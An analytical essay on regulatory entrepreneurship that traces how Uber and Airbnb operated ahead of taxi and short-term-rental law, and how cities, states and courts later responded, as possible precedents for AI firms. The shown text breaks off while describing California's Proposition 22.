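# Uber, Airbnb and regulatory entrepreneurship as precedents for AI firms moving ahead of the law

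## What is regulatory entrepreneurship, and when does it work?

Regulatory entrepreneurship is a business strategy in which a company enters a market that the law restricts, or does not clearly allow, and plans to get the law changed. The best-known examples are Uber, whose phone app connects passengers with drivers, and Airbnb, which connects travellers with people who let out homes and rooms. Both grew quickly in the 2010s while officials in many cities considered their services illegal, and both then persuaded many governments to rewrite the rules. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also release products before legislators and courts have settled the law on them. Uber and Airbnb are therefore a natural comparison, both for people who want AI to develop without prior permission and for people who fear that AI firms will become too entrenched to regulate.

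### The rules that stood in the way

Many cities require every taxi to have a medallion, a transferable licence that the city issues in limited numbers. In *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), Michael Kang traces the system to the 1930s, when cities wanted to raise fares and bring order to a trade with too many cabs. By 1934 about half of American cities with more than 100,000 people restricted entry to the trade. Uber's drivers had no medallions, but the company argued that taxi rules did not apply to it because it only brokered rides between passengers and independent contractors.

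Airbnb's hosts ran into limits on short-term rentals, in which someone rents out a home or room for a brief stay, often under 30 days. Many cities allowed only hotels and similar businesses to offer such stays.

Because most of these rules were local, the companies could also ask higher levels of government to override them. US states can usually override, or preempt, city rules, and Congress can preempt state rules. Kang notes that ride-hailing firms often asked state legislators to preempt city rules because their lobbying sometimes worked better at the state level than in cities.

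### A business plan that includes the law

Two law professors, Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, named the strategy. In a preprint of *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016), they defined it as "entering" a type of business where "changing the law is a significant part of the business plan". The published version (Pollman and Barry, 2017) has "pursuing" instead of "entering", which seems to leave more room for a company that decides to change the law after it has started.

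Ordinary corporate lobbying mostly protects existing, legal businesses. US carmakers have long lobbied against stricter fuel-efficiency rules, but their founding plans did not depend on legalizing cars. Banks spent years lobbying against limits on where they could open branches, while making money within those limits. Tesla's founders, by contrast, decided from the beginning that they had to sell electric cars directly to customers, which conflicted with laws in many states requiring manufacturers to sell through independent dealers.

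The strategy also differs from regulatory arbitrage, in which a company accepts the rules as they are but changes the form of a deal, not its substance, so that a more favourable rule applies. A regulatory entrepreneur takes on the risk that the rule applies and tries to get rid of the rule. In practice, the two strategies can overlap. In *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet* (2017), a response to Pollman and Barry, Tim Wu points out that the most successful of these companies used "mimicry", making conduct that might be illegal look like legal conduct. Uber's claim to be a broker and not a taxi firm is partly arbitrage.

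Pollman and Barry admit that the category is a matter of degree, and they apply it to lines of business, not whole companies. Google's self-driving cars needed new laws, for example, but its search engine did not. In their account, a company can also succeed without a new statute, such as when a regulator credibly promises not to enforce a rule that is still on the books.

### The tactics

Companies usually begin by operating illegally or in a grey area. A statute read literally may cover the new service, but the company can reply that legislators never had it in mind, since the technology did not exist when they wrote the law. Pollman and Barry think the companies are not mainly concerned with whether this reading is correct. They quote Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit, who reasoned that Airbnb could become a viable global business before officials could debate,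 pass and enforce a rule against it.

Companies use the time they gain to grow. A company is too big to ban when it has so many users that officials would face a serious political backlash for shutting it down. This helps explain why Uber was willing to sell rides at a loss. FanDuel and DraftKings, which run fantasy-sports contests for money, each spent more than $100 million on television advertising. When New York's attorney general ordered them to stop in 2015, DraftKings responded by citing its more than half a million customers in the state.

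Companies then turn those customers into a political force. FanDuel gathered over 145,000 petition signatures in two weeks, and Uber and Airbnb ran bigger campaigns through their apps and clubs of hosts. Pollman and Barry explain the method with the "bootleggers and Baptists" model from political economy. Both groups supported limits on liquor sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the limits removed legal competition, and the bootleggers benefited from having respectable allies. Regulatory entrepreneurs are in the bootleggers' position, but they create their own respectable allies by finding drivers who need the income, or hosts who would otherwise struggle with the rent, and putting them in advertisements.

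Regulatory entrepreneurs also lobby in conventional ways. Tesla spent over half a million dollars a year on lobbyists in Texas. Hyperloop Technologies, a startup that hoped to send passengers through vacuum tubes, put Barack Obama's 2012 campaign manager on its board before its legal battles began.

### The conditions for success

According to Pollman and Barry, the strategy best suits a business that can add users quickly and cheaply, such as an app, rather than one that does custom work for each client, such as an advertising agency. The company should also be in frequent contact with its users and know where they live, because legislators listen more to their own constituents. Appealing to both rich and poor helps too. Research by the political scientist Martin Gilens suggests that US policy is hard to change and that the chances are best when high earners want the change. People on lower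 incomes supply the stories that win public sympathy.

Whether the strategy works also depends on the penalty for breaking the law. If the only penalty is a fine, a company can pay it and carry on, but the threat of prison is a stronger deterrent. In some states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, so mobile-payment companies have been less willing to risk breaking the law.

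State and local law is also easier to change than national law. It can change before a startup runs out of money, and the politics costs less. Candidates in New York City's 2013 mayoral race had raised about $35 million two months before the vote, while spending on the 2012 federal elections came to roughly $7 billion. A company can start in friendly places and survive losing in several others. It also wants elected officials to decide, rather than federal judges, because the judges serve for life and have little reason to care about a petition. But a slow court case can still give the company time to sign up more users.

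Regulatory entrepreneurship requires investors who will tolerate legal risk and years of losses. Airbnb expected to lose $150 million in 2015, when its valuation was almost $25 billion. An established company has more to lose, since a major change in the law could damage its existing business. Pollman and Barry think this is one reason so many regulatory entrepreneurs are startups.

### Four cases, and a harder one

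Napster let people share music files, many of them under copyright, and the record industry's trade association sued it in federal court. The lawsuit brought Napster publicity and more users, but neither helped once it lost, and the company went bankrupt. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television to subscribers over the internet, lobbied Congress and the Federal Communications Commission before and after it lost in the Supreme Court in 2014. It also went bankrupt.

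Both failures fit the theory, but they don't show which condition mattered most, because each company faced national law, unelected judges and a private opponent together. Kang thinks the private opponent mattered most. A record label or television network can sue on its own behalf without public support, so the defendant's popularity helps very little. In his view, the strategy works only when it is up to the government whether to act.

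The makers of video recorders were in much the same position as Napster, but they won. If recording copyrighted programmes at home was infringement, they were potentially liable and had no viable business. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984, largely on the basis of fair use, the US copyright doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Pollman and Barry note that even after oral argument, most of the justices leaned against Sony.

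Federal Express began lobbying hard for the deregulation of air cargo in 1976, and Congress passed the law in 1977, which is very fast for a federal statute. Much of this was luck. Its largest competitor, Flying Tiger Line, switched to supporting deregulation, and the chair of the House aviation subcommittee, which had blocked earlier attempts, represented the district where Flying Tiger had its headquarters. Alfred Kahn, who led the agency that regulated Federal Express, was also an ally. Pollman and Barry call this a borderline case because Federal Express did not start out planning to change the law.

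Four cases cannot establish much. Pollman and Barry also drew their conditions largely from famous companies, a group that likely includes few of the startups that regulators shut down early. The conditions are better treated as factors that change a company's odds than as a test it passes or fails.

Electric scooters are a more useful test of these conditions, because the companies met most of them and still lost. Bird and Lime had apps and rich investors, dealt with local officials, and passed 10 million rides within a year of launching. They put their scooters on city streets without permission. When Santa Monica moved to regulate them, they shut down service there and urged riders to email officials and rally outside City Hall. The campaign failed despite the companies' rapid growth, and Kang gives several reasons. Many residents saw the scooters as a nuisance. The companies were not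 replacing an unpopular industry, as Uber was, and they had no large group of drivers with an income to defend.

### When the company wins and the public does not

Pollman and Barry are cautiously optimistic about the strategy's effect on the law. They argue that a bad rule can survive for decades if it benefits a small group a lot and harms everyone else a little, since only the small group has much reason to fight over it. The number of taxi medallions in New York City rose from about 12,000 to about 13,000 in seventy-five years, while Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four. A company that profits from removing such a rule has a reason to organise the people the rule harms.

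But a company can organise people against a good rule in the same way. Pollman and Barry imagine a town that relaxes its limits on water pollution even though its river flows on through other cities. Local voters might support the company that asked for this, because most of the harm falls on people who cannot vote there. Popular support is also weak evidence that a rule should change when users do not understand what they are giving up, or when the product is something like gambling, where many people fail to look after their own interests.

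Even a good reform may be narrower than it looks. The reform Tesla won in New Jersey allowed direct sales only by makers of zero-emission vehicles that the state had licensed before 2014, which in effect meant Tesla. Elio Motors, which planned to sell a very efficient petrol car for $6,800, would not have qualified. In Ohio, a group called ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on a failed ballot measure that would have legalised marijuana but restricted growing to ten sites, all owned by its backers.

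### Thierer's defence of evasion

Adam Thierer's *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (2020) makes a broader and much more enthusiastic case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published the book while he was at the Mercatus Center. Thierer describes evasive entrepreneurs as innovators who do not always conform to social or legal norms. He had explained in *The Many Forms of Entrepreneurialism* (2018), on the Technology Liberation Front blog, that regulatory entrepreneurs are the subset who set out to change the law, while others may not even know what the law is. He defends evasive entrepreneurs as part of "permissionless innovation", the view that governments should allow experiments with new technology by default and deal with harms as they appear.

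His argument starts from what he calls the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than law. By the time officials understand one product, others have arrived, and people are so used to the first that it is very hard to take away. Stricter enforcement can backfire, because people who think a rule is senseless may evade it more.

Thierer then makes what he says may be his most controversial claim, that courts and legislatures have largely stopped restraining the US government and that innovation can provide some of that restraint instead. His Cato Unbound essay *Voice, Exit, and Innovation* draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who held that complaints to an institution ("voice") carry more weight when people can also leave it ("exit"). Economists had argued for decades, with almost no success, that cities should open up their taxi markets. The debate changed within a few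 years after Uber gave passengers an alternative.

Not every innovator has this opportunity. Some technologies are "born free", with no existing regulations that apply to them, while others are "born captive". In the podcast episode *When Innovation Breaks Rules*, Thierer gives the example of drones, which came under the Federal Aviation Administration straight away. A company in that position has far less chance to build a following before it deals with a regulator.

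Thierer accepts that some technologies carry more serious risks and deserve a formal regulatory response, but he wants preemptive restrictions to be a last resort and generally prefers informal standards and after-the-fact lawsuits. A later podcast summary from the R Street Institute, *Adam Thierer on Evasive Entrepreneurship as Technology Liberation*, concedes that people can use evasion for bad ends and gives the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried as the example.

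The weak point in Thierer's argument is the pacing problem itself. If people's reliance on a product makes it hard to withdraw, it does so whether the rule the product broke protected passengers or taxi owners. Thierer sees this as a check on regulators, but one could equally see it as a way to make some later legal decisions difficult or impractical. His exception for serious risks also offers less protection than it seems to, since officials may only recognise a risk once millions of people depend on the product.

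### Enforcement and public opinion

Wu's response to Pollman and Barry came three years before Thierer's book, but it addresses this problem. Wu agrees that some tolerance makes sense, because someone has to prompt a second look at a law. He also thinks that some law avoidance is a way of escaping burdens that other people carry, and not much better than tax evasion. So he wants officials to enforce old laws, sometimes vigorously, unless a law is so obviously obsolete that enforcing it would be ridiculous. Enforcement starts a public argument about whether the law's original purpose still matters. By this reasoning, quiet non-enforcement is a bad way to settle things, because it suits the company as well as a new statute would but avoids the public argument.

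Kang's position is closer to Thierer's, but his argument depends on voters. He describes this kind of lawbreaking as a "quasi-referendum" in which people try the service, officials see how they react, and the law follows. If Uber had obeyed San Francisco's early order to stop, most residents would never have found out what was at stake. The public can also reject a service, as it did with scooters and later with Airbnb in New York, where complaints about rents and noisy guests helped turn opinion against the company. These rejections are a problem for Thierer's view that nobody can remove such products once they are in use.

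This is an odd sort of referendum, though, because one side subsidises the product while people are deciding and then campaigns through an app on their phones. Kang concedes that critics could call such campaigns deceptive, and he does not claim they are a model of democracy. The harms in his examples were also easy to notice, such as scooters blocking the pavement and noisy tourists next door. When a harm takes years to appear, or falls mostly on people who never use the product, trying the product will not teach voters much about how to regulate it.

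## How did Uber overturn taxi regulation, and who bore the cost?

Uber launched in San Francisco in July 2010 as UberCab, an app for booking state-licensed limousines. Taxi drivers complained that a limousine arriving minutes after someone pressed a button was doing a taxi's job. On 19 October the city's transport agency ordered the company to stop, and the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, sent a similar notice the next day. Ryan Graves, then Uber's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the company would cooperate but had no plans to close. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating.

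Very little happened for almost two years. *How Ridesourcing went from 'Rogue' to Mainstream in San Francisco* (Flores Dewey and Rayle, 2016) found no evidence that the commission tried to enforce its order. The commission had few enforcement staff and was also responsible for railways, electricity and gas. Uber raised another $11 million in February 2011 and used it to expand to 16 more cities while both orders were still formally in effect.

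### How California made ride-hailing legal

Lyft and Sidecar put unlicensed drivers on the road before Uber did, launching services in 2012 in which people drove passengers in their own cars. Uber first asked the commission to shut them down and warned that it would copy them if the commission did nothing. In August the commission's enforcement staff ordered Lyft and Sidecar to stop, citing penalties of up to $5,000 or three months in jail for each day of violations. Both kept operating. Pollman and Barry expect the threat of prison to deter companies, but here it had little effect, probably because nobody thought the state would carry it out.

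In November the staff issued $20,000 citations to all three companies, which then began to lobby for new rules. Lyft hired a former chief of staff to Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, and a petition drew only slightly more than 6,000 signatures. Flores Dewey and Rayle give at least as much weight to two officials who wanted ride-hailing to succeed. Mayor Ed Lee, who was courting technology companies after the recession, kept the city's transport agency from claiming jurisdiction. Michael Peevey, the commission's president, took the issue away from the enforcement staff. In January 2013 the commission suspended its orders and cancelled the fines in return for proof of insurance and background checks on drivers.

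Conditions in San Francisco, Uber's home city, also helped the company. In a 2001 test, consultants phoned for a taxi 588 times and only 237 cabs arrived. A 1978 ballot measure had also spread the city's medallions among many holders and removed their resale value, so the taxi trade had no rich owners to lead a fight. Ride-hailing became legal there while the services were still fairly small, although Uber may later have become too big to ban.

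The companies lost most of the legal arguments. Uber claimed that the commission had no power to regulate it because it provided an internet information service. Lyft and Sidecar claimed that passengers' payments were voluntary. The commission rejected these claims in its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013). It cited its 1965 ruling, in a case about a skating rink that wanted to give customers free rides, that even free transport counts as paid if the business benefits from it. But the commission used its broad powers to create a new legal category, the transportation network company, for businesses that use an app to connect passengers with people driving their own cars.

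The commissioners adopted the rules unanimously on 19 September 2013. Each company needed a state permit and at least $1 million of insurance per incident. It had to train drivers, check their criminal and driving records, and make sure each car passed a 19-point inspection. Drivers could not pick up passengers who hailed them on the street.

In return, the companies escaped the main features of taxi regulation. They could add as many cars as they liked without a licence for each one, and they could set their own fares. They also ran most of the safety checks themselves. A gap in insurance coverage became obvious on New Year's Eve, when a driver for UberX, Uber's service using private cars, killed a six-year-old girl, Sophia Liu. The driver had the app open but no passenger, so Uber's insurance did not cover the accident. California legislators extended the coverage requirement to such cases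 in 2014.

By July 2015, 22 states had adopted similar rules. In San Francisco, the average taxi's monthly trips fell from 1,424 in 2012 to 504 in 2014. According to an essay published by the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project, Uber drivers also took on costs that taxi companies used to bear, such as car maintenance. Whether those drivers should count as employees became a separate legal fight.

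### New York backs down

By 2015 Uber had far more political strength, and in New York it used nearly all of the tactics that Pollman and Barry describe. The number of licensed black cars, the class that included Uber's, had risen from about 10,000 to more than 28,000 in 18 months, according to WNYC's *The Fight Between City Hall And Uber*. Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a bill to restrict new licences while the city studied the effect on traffic. The bill would have limited growth to 1 per cent, or about 200 cars, over the next year, whereas Uber had planned to add 10,000 drivers.

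In mid-July Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its New York app. When users selected it, the cars vanished from the map, the estimated wait rose to 25 minutes, and the app displayed a prompt to email the mayor and the city council. In the example CBS News published, the normal wait was three minutes. Uber told Quartz that 25 minutes was a rough estimate of waits after a year under the cap, since 25,000 New Yorkers were using the app for the first time every week. But the bill would not have removed any existing cars from the road. The empty map made the bill look much more drastic than it was, and a passenger glancing at it had no way to check the estimate.

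Pollman and Barry report that City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. Uber also offered free rides to a protest and ran television ads arguing that the cap would hurt people of color. WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015) reports that some of the consultants behind the ads had already beaten de Blasio in a fight over charter schools. On 22 July, the day before the scheduled vote, Governor Andrew Cuomo publicly backed Uber.

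The city dropped the bill that same day. It agreed to a four-month study with no cap in the meantime, and Uber promised more wheelchair-accessible vehicles and data on its rides, according to the Los Angeles Times. City officials said they had offered something similar early in the negotiations, so the emails may have mattered less than they seemed to. New York did cap ride-hailing vehicles in 2018.

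### Portland and its suburbs

Uber began in Portland, Oregon, by asking the city's taxi board in September 2013 to relax its rules for hired black cars, including one that made customers book an hour ahead. The board made no decision. Uber instead launched in Vancouver, across the river in Washington State, and then in four of Portland's suburbs, whose mayors had invited it. Suburban passengers could take an Uber into Portland but could not take one home. Brooke Steger, Uber's regional manager, admitted to Splinter that the company knew this would increase the pressure on the city.

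Uber launched in Portland in early December 2014 without permission, and the city sued within days. More than 7,000 people signed Uber's petition in four hours. Before Christmas the two sides reached a deal. Uber would pause until 9 April while the city rewrote its rules, but could return after that date even if there were no new rules, as Lorenzetti (2014) reported in *Uber drives out of Portland (for now)*. The city therefore had to finish by 9 April if it wanted new rules in place when Uber returned.

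Portland's officials had a reasonable case for taking their time. They agreed that the taxi system was bad. The city had only 460 cab permits, and a 2012 report put drivers' average net income at $6.22 an hour. But the officials wanted any replacement to keep the duties that taxis had accepted, such as providing accessible cars and round-the-clock service. In 2017 the city found that Uber had used a software tool called Greyball to stop 16 officials from booking rides while the company had no permit. *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (Fortune, 2017) reported that the city did not fine Uber.

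### Austin votes, and Texas overrules it

In December 2015 Austin's city council voted to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft objected that their own checks were enough. They gathered signatures to force a referendum and spent more than $8 million on the campaign, but in May 2016 voters sided with the city by 56 per cent to 44. Both companies suspended service two days later. Other companies, including the non-profit RideAustin, entered the market and accepted fingerprinting, so ride-hailing was clearly possible under the rule.

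Uber and Lyft then lobbied the Texas legislature. House Bill 100, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on 29 May 2017, created a statewide permit, required background checks but not fingerprints, and preempted city rules. The companies returned to Austin the same day.

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and later its chief executive, had compared the company to a candidate in a political race. Public Citizen's *Disrupting Democracy* (2016) quotes him as saying that a product, unlike a candidate, has to win "98 to 2". Uber lost the vote in Austin but still got the law it wanted from the state. This complicates Kang's description of such lawbreaking as a "quasi-referendum", because Austin held a real referendum and its result lasted only a year. State rules can be defended on the grounds that many rides cross city boundaries, drivers would find it hard to follow separate requirements for every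 suburb, and state legislators are also elected. But these reasons support having a common safety standard more than they support choosing the weaker one.

Texas was following a national pattern. By mid-2017, 48 states and the District of Columbia had passed some kind of ride-hailing law, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute. In 2018, the National League of Cities counted 41 states that preempted at least some local rules. The two totals measure different things, since some of the state laws dealt only with matters like insurance.

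### What the Uber Files added

The public record of these fights came mostly from officials, court papers and Uber's own announcements. In July 2022 The Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists began publishing stories from the Uber Files, a leak of more than 124,000 internal documents from 2013 to 2017. The source was Mark MacGann, who had led Uber's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

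In October 2015, after Marseille police restricted Uber's service, MacGann texted Emmanuel Macron, then France's economy minister, to ask for help. Macron replied that he would look into it personally, and the police soon narrowed their order. The texts show that Uber had direct access to a minister, but not that he caused the police to change course. Macron has defended his support for Uber as part of his job of bringing employment to France.

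The evidence is stronger for the "kill switch", a procedure for cutting off a local office's computers from Uber's central systems. The Guardian found that Uber used it during raids at least 12 times, in six countries. In one 2015 email, Kalanick told staff to use it in Amsterdam. The emails alone cannot settle the allegation that this was obstruction of justice. Kalanick's spokesperson said that he never authorised any obstruction and that companies commonly use such tools to protect customers' privacy and their own intellectual property.

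In a 2014 message in the files, Uber's head of global communications told a colleague, with an expletive, that the company sometimes had problems because it was just illegal. That is hard to reconcile with Uber's public confidence that it was working in a legal grey area, though the message was one exasperated remark and not a legal opinion. Uber responded to the leak by saying it would not make excuses for past behaviour that conflicted with its present values, and asked the public to judge it on the five years since Kalanick left as chief executive.

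### The medallion collapse

New York's taxi medallions sold for about $200,000 in 2002 and more than $1 million in 2014. By 2021 many were selling for less than $100,000. The city has about 13,600 medallions, so a fall of $900,000 each comes to roughly $12 billion.

Uber caused only part of medallion owners' losses, because much of the value they lost came from inflated prices. In 2019 Brian Rosenthal of The New York Times showed that industry leaders had pushed up medallion prices and steered buyers, many of them immigrant drivers, into loans they could not afford. Some borrowers put no money down, and many paid only interest. Medallion prices rose fivefold while drivers' incomes barely changed. The city promoted medallions as an investment and made more than $850 million from selling them and taxing their resale.

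Rosenthal also found that revenue per cab had dropped by only about 10 per cent since Uber's arrival in 2011. Comparing that with the 90 per cent fall in medallion prices understates Uber's role, because the price of a medallion depends on expected profit, not revenue. If a cab brings in $100 and costs $80 to run, a 10 per cent fall in revenue halves the profit. Buyers had also been paying for the expectation that the city would keep competitors out, and Uber destroyed that expectation. Most plausibly, reckless lending created a bubble that would have burst at some point, and ride-hailing helped to burst it and made a recovery much less likely.

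The economist Gordon Tullock described the problem in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). When a city restricts taxis, the first owners get a windfall. Later owners pay full market price for the privilege, so they earn only an ordinary return but bear the whole loss if the restriction ends. Pollman and Barry are right that the medallion limit benefited a small group at the public's expense, but by 2014 many in that group had already sold their medallions to drivers with large debts.

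Relief did not come until November 2021, when, after taxi drivers had held a 15-day hunger strike, the city reached an agreement with Marblegate, the largest holder of medallion loans. The drivers' union had put the average debt at about $550,000. Marblegate would cut each eligible loan to $200,000, of which the city would pay $30,000 and guarantee the remaining $170,000. The lender and the taxpayers covered the cost of the deal, and Uber was not a party to it.

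### Australia sends Uber a bill

In March 2024, just as the trial was due to begin, Uber agreed to pay A$271.8 million (about US$178 million) to settle a class action in the Supreme Court of Victoria. More than 8,000 Australian taxi and hire-car owners, operators and drivers had joined the action, alleging that Uber harmed them by knowingly launching with unlicensed drivers and cars.

The settlement did not establish that Uber broke the law. The sum was modest, at less than A$34,000 per claimant before legal fees and about half a per cent of Uber's global revenue in 2023. Uber said it had also contributed to state compensation schemes for the taxi industry. States funded these partly through levies on rides, so passengers probably bore some of the cost.

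The case supports Kang's point that private opponents are harder to beat than officials. But litigation has been much less promising in the United States. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by Chicago taxi owners, reasoning that a medallion gives its owner the right to operate a taxi but no right to be free of competition.

### What riders gained

The best-known estimate of the benefit to passengers comes from *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (2016), by Peter Cohen, Robert Hahn, Jonathan Hall and colleagues. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that people would have paid for something and what they did pay. It is usually hard to measure because prices tend to rise with demand. The economists got around this by using Uber's "surge" pricing, which multiplies fares when cars are scarce. Uber's software calculated a precise multiplier and then rounded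 it, so two passengers in almost identical conditions could see noticeably different prices. By comparing how often such passengers booked at each price, the economists could work out how much people valued the ride.

"Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus: The Case of Uber" analyzed almost 50 million UberX sessions from 2015 and found that passengers gained about $1.60 for every dollar they spent. Their gains that year totaled $2.9 billion across New York, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and an estimated $6.8 billion nationwide.

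Two of the five authors worked for Uber, although the method is clever and does not rely on the company's claims about how much people liked the service. The bigger limitation is that the estimate leaves out traffic congestion, taxi drivers' losses and the investor money that subsidised many fares. It also measures how people respond to a price change on the spot, when they may have few alternatives, rather than how they would have travelled if Uber had never existed.

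Even after a large discount for these problems, riders' gains were probably substantial, and they recurred every year, while the fall in medallion prices happened once. Part of that fall was a transfer from owners to riders, since medallions had been valuable because there were too few taxis. So riders as a group may well have gained more than medallion owners lost. But the gains were a few dollars a trip for millions of people, and the losses included the life savings of several thousand drivers. Neither California's 2013 rules nor the deal that ended New York's 2015 fight required Uber to compensate them.

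## Did the legal victories of Airbnb and Uber last?

Airbnb began in San Francisco in 2007, when Brian Chesky and Joe Gebbia rented out air mattresses in their flat to people attending a design conference. The city banned most residential lets of under 30 days, but officials enforced the ban mainly when someone complained. In 2014 the San Francisco Chronicle counted nearly 5,000 Airbnb listings in the city, most of them for whole homes. That October the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 7 to 4 to legalise short-term rentals. Pollman and Barry count this change among Airbnb's successes.

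### San Francisco tightens the rules

The new law took effect in February 2015. Residents could rent out their own homes for short stays if they registered with the city, carried insurance and paid hotel tax. They could rent out the whole home for up to 90 nights a year while they were away, with no limit on nights when they were there. Critics said the city had no way of knowing whether a host was at home. They put Proposition F on the November 2015 ballot. It would have set a single limit of 75 nights, required regular reports from platforms and allowed neighbours to sue. Airbnb spent more than $8 million opposing it, while supporters spent less than $1 million. Voters rejected it by about 55 per cent to 45.

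The vote kept the 2014 law in place, but the supervisors could still change it, and most hosts were ignoring the requirement to register. In June 2016 the supervisors voted to fine platforms that listed unregistered homes. Airbnb sued, relying on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The city then rewrote the rule so that Airbnb could list an unregistered home but could not take a fee for booking it.

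A federal judge refused to block the revised rule that November, and in May 2017 Airbnb settled, agreeing to collect hosts' registration numbers and remove hosts who had none. Listings roughly halved when the deadline arrived in January 2018, although McGill's UPGO lab, which studies short-term rentals, described the drop as temporary. Airbnb kept its main gain, because residents can still let their homes legally, but it lost the income from hosts who had ignored the conditions.

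### New York goes after the bookings

Airbnb never won a comparable law in New York. Since the late 1960s, the city's rules have allowed stays of under 30 days in ordinary homes only for up to two guests who share the home with a permanent occupant. The city estimates that by 2018 hosts were illegally letting as many as 18,000 homes. Hell Gate, a local news site, reports 11,934 complaints and about 15,000 violations between 2017 and 2021. Officials could penalise individual hosts but could not force platforms to take down illegal listings.

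According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023), the city designed Local Law 18 to avoid repeating its earlier failures. One was a 2018 law that a federal judge blocked on privacy grounds because it required platforms to hand over data about hosts. Local Law 18, which the council adopted in January 2022, requires hosts to register and platforms to check each registration through the city's verification system before processing a booking. Hosts must live in the home and be there during the stay. Rent-regulated homes do not qualify, and landlords can bar registrations in their buildings.

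A judge dismissed Airbnb's challenge to New York City's registration law in August 2023, and enforcement began on 5 September. The city started with the platforms, according to its *Registration Law* page. Officials therefore had a handful of companies to supervise instead of thousands of hosts.

Short-term listings fell quickly. In July 2023 AirDNA, which sells data on short-term rentals, counted 21,900 Airbnb listings for stays under 30 nights. A year later it counted 3,700, a fall of 83 per cent. WNYC's *These Bed-Stuy blocks lost 80% of their Airbnbs* (2024) reported a fall from more than 12,000 to fewer than 2,000. The two counts evidently measured different things, but they fell by very similar percentages.

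Many of these homes stayed on Airbnb. Skift (2023) reported that listings for stays of 30 days or more rose by 48 per cent to 34,900 during the summer of 2023. That is an increase of about 11,300, while short-stay listings fell by 17,900. Airbnb therefore kept a large business in the city, but mostly in longer stays instead of the short stays it had built that business on.

The city has since kept the law in place. In March 2026 council leaders refused Airbnb's request to suspend it for two months around the football World Cup. The New York City Office of Special Enforcement reported in September that just over 3,500 hosts were registered. On 30 November Chesky proposed letting people rent out their primary homes whenever their leases allow it, with Airbnb collecting hotel taxes. City Hall replied that it was not seeking any changes, according to EconoTimes' *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules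 as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals* (2026).

### Barcelona plans to end legal lets too

Barcelona intends to go further and end tourist lets that already have a licence. A Catalan decree that came into force on 9 November 2023 gives it the legal basis. In towns with a housing shortage or many tourist flats, the decree replaced open-ended permission with five-year permits, which owners can renew only if local planning rules allow tourist use. Mayor Jaume Collboni announced in June 2024 that Barcelona's rules would not allow it, so existing permissions run out on 9 November 2028.

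This reversal has not happened yet. The number of licences rose from 10,101 in June 2024 to 10,627 in October 2026, according to El Folio's *Barcelona prevé eliminar sus 10.600 pisos turísticos en 2028* (2026), and exceptional extensions could keep some flats open until 2033. Barcelona has a municipal election due in May 2027. The city has continued to prepare, however, and in November 2026 Barna News' *Barcelona Approves Housing Rules to Limit Short-Term Lets* (2026) reported a change to the city plan that would allow the restrictions.

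European law could still cause difficulties for Barcelona's decision to eliminate tourist flats by 2028. When the European Commission proposed new housing legislation in September 2026, city officials said that the Commission was backing the decision (Tot Barcelona, *Barcelona diu que la Comissió Europea avala la decisió*, 2026). But Apartur, the association of tourist-flat owners, told idealista/news that the proposal sets very demanding conditions for such restrictions. The owners have a stronger complaint than New York's unregistered hosts did, because they obtained licences and followed the rules.

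### Did Airbnb raise rents?

Both cities justified their rules mainly by the harm to people who need housing. This harm is hard to measure because hosts may favour neighbourhoods that are becoming fashionable, where rents would have risen anyway. Miquel-Àngel Garcia-López and colleagues addressed this problem in *Do Short-Term Rental Platforms Affect Housing Markets?* (2020), a study of Barcelona. They used each neighbourhood's tourist attractions to predict where listings would appear, and Google searches for Airbnb to predict when. They could then test whether rents rose faster near the attractions as Airbnb became more popular.

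The economists estimated that Airbnb raised rents by 1.9 per cent and sale prices by 4.6 per cent in a neighbourhood with average Airbnb activity. In the tenth of neighbourhoods with the most activity, the increases were 7 and 17 per cent. Other effects of a tourism boom could explain some of these increases, although the economists allowed for separate trends in different neighbourhoods and got similar results using other methods.

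Evidence from New York suggests that removing Airbnb listings lowered rents only slightly, if at all. *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?*, a 2026 analysis published on Substack, compared rents before and after Local Law 18 in neighbourhoods with many Airbnb listings and in those with few. Its best estimate is that the law saved a typical renter $52 a year. The range of uncertainty runs from a saving of $175 to an extra cost of $71, so the law may have had no effect on rents.

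One reason is that short lets made up only 0.59 per cent of New York's rental homes before the law. Another is that 42 per cent of the affected listings had switched to stays of at least 30 nights by January 2024. The analysis also found that hosts in poorer areas lost more relative to local incomes, including many in south-east Queens who had been letting spare floors near the airport. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that the law helped renters much, although it is one person's work, uses advertised rents, and compares neighbourhoods, so it would miss any benefit that spread evenly across the city.

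These findings are compatible because Airbnb can push up rents sharply in a few tourist districts and still make little difference to a whole city's housing shortage. Residents of those districts had a real grievance, which was enough to build support for the rules, whether or not the rules later brought rents down.

### Proposition 22

Uber's most valuable legal victory concerned its drivers. In 2018 California's supreme court adopted the "ABC test", which presumes that a worker is an employee. To treat a worker as an independent contractor, a company must show that it does not control how the worker does the job, that the work is outside the company's usual business, and that the worker has an established trade of their own. The second condition was especially hard for Uber to meet, since driving passengers looks like its usual business. A 2019 state law, AB 5, extended the test to most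 industries. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees.

Before that order took effect, the companies asked voters to exempt them. Proposition 22, on the November 2020 ballot, made app-based drivers independent contractors as long as they could choose their hours, refuse jobs and work for competitors. In return, it gave drivers accident insurance, a health subsidy if they drove enough hours, and guaranteed pay of at least 120 per cent of the minimum wage plus a payment per mile. It did not give them overtime, paid sick leave or unemployment insurance.

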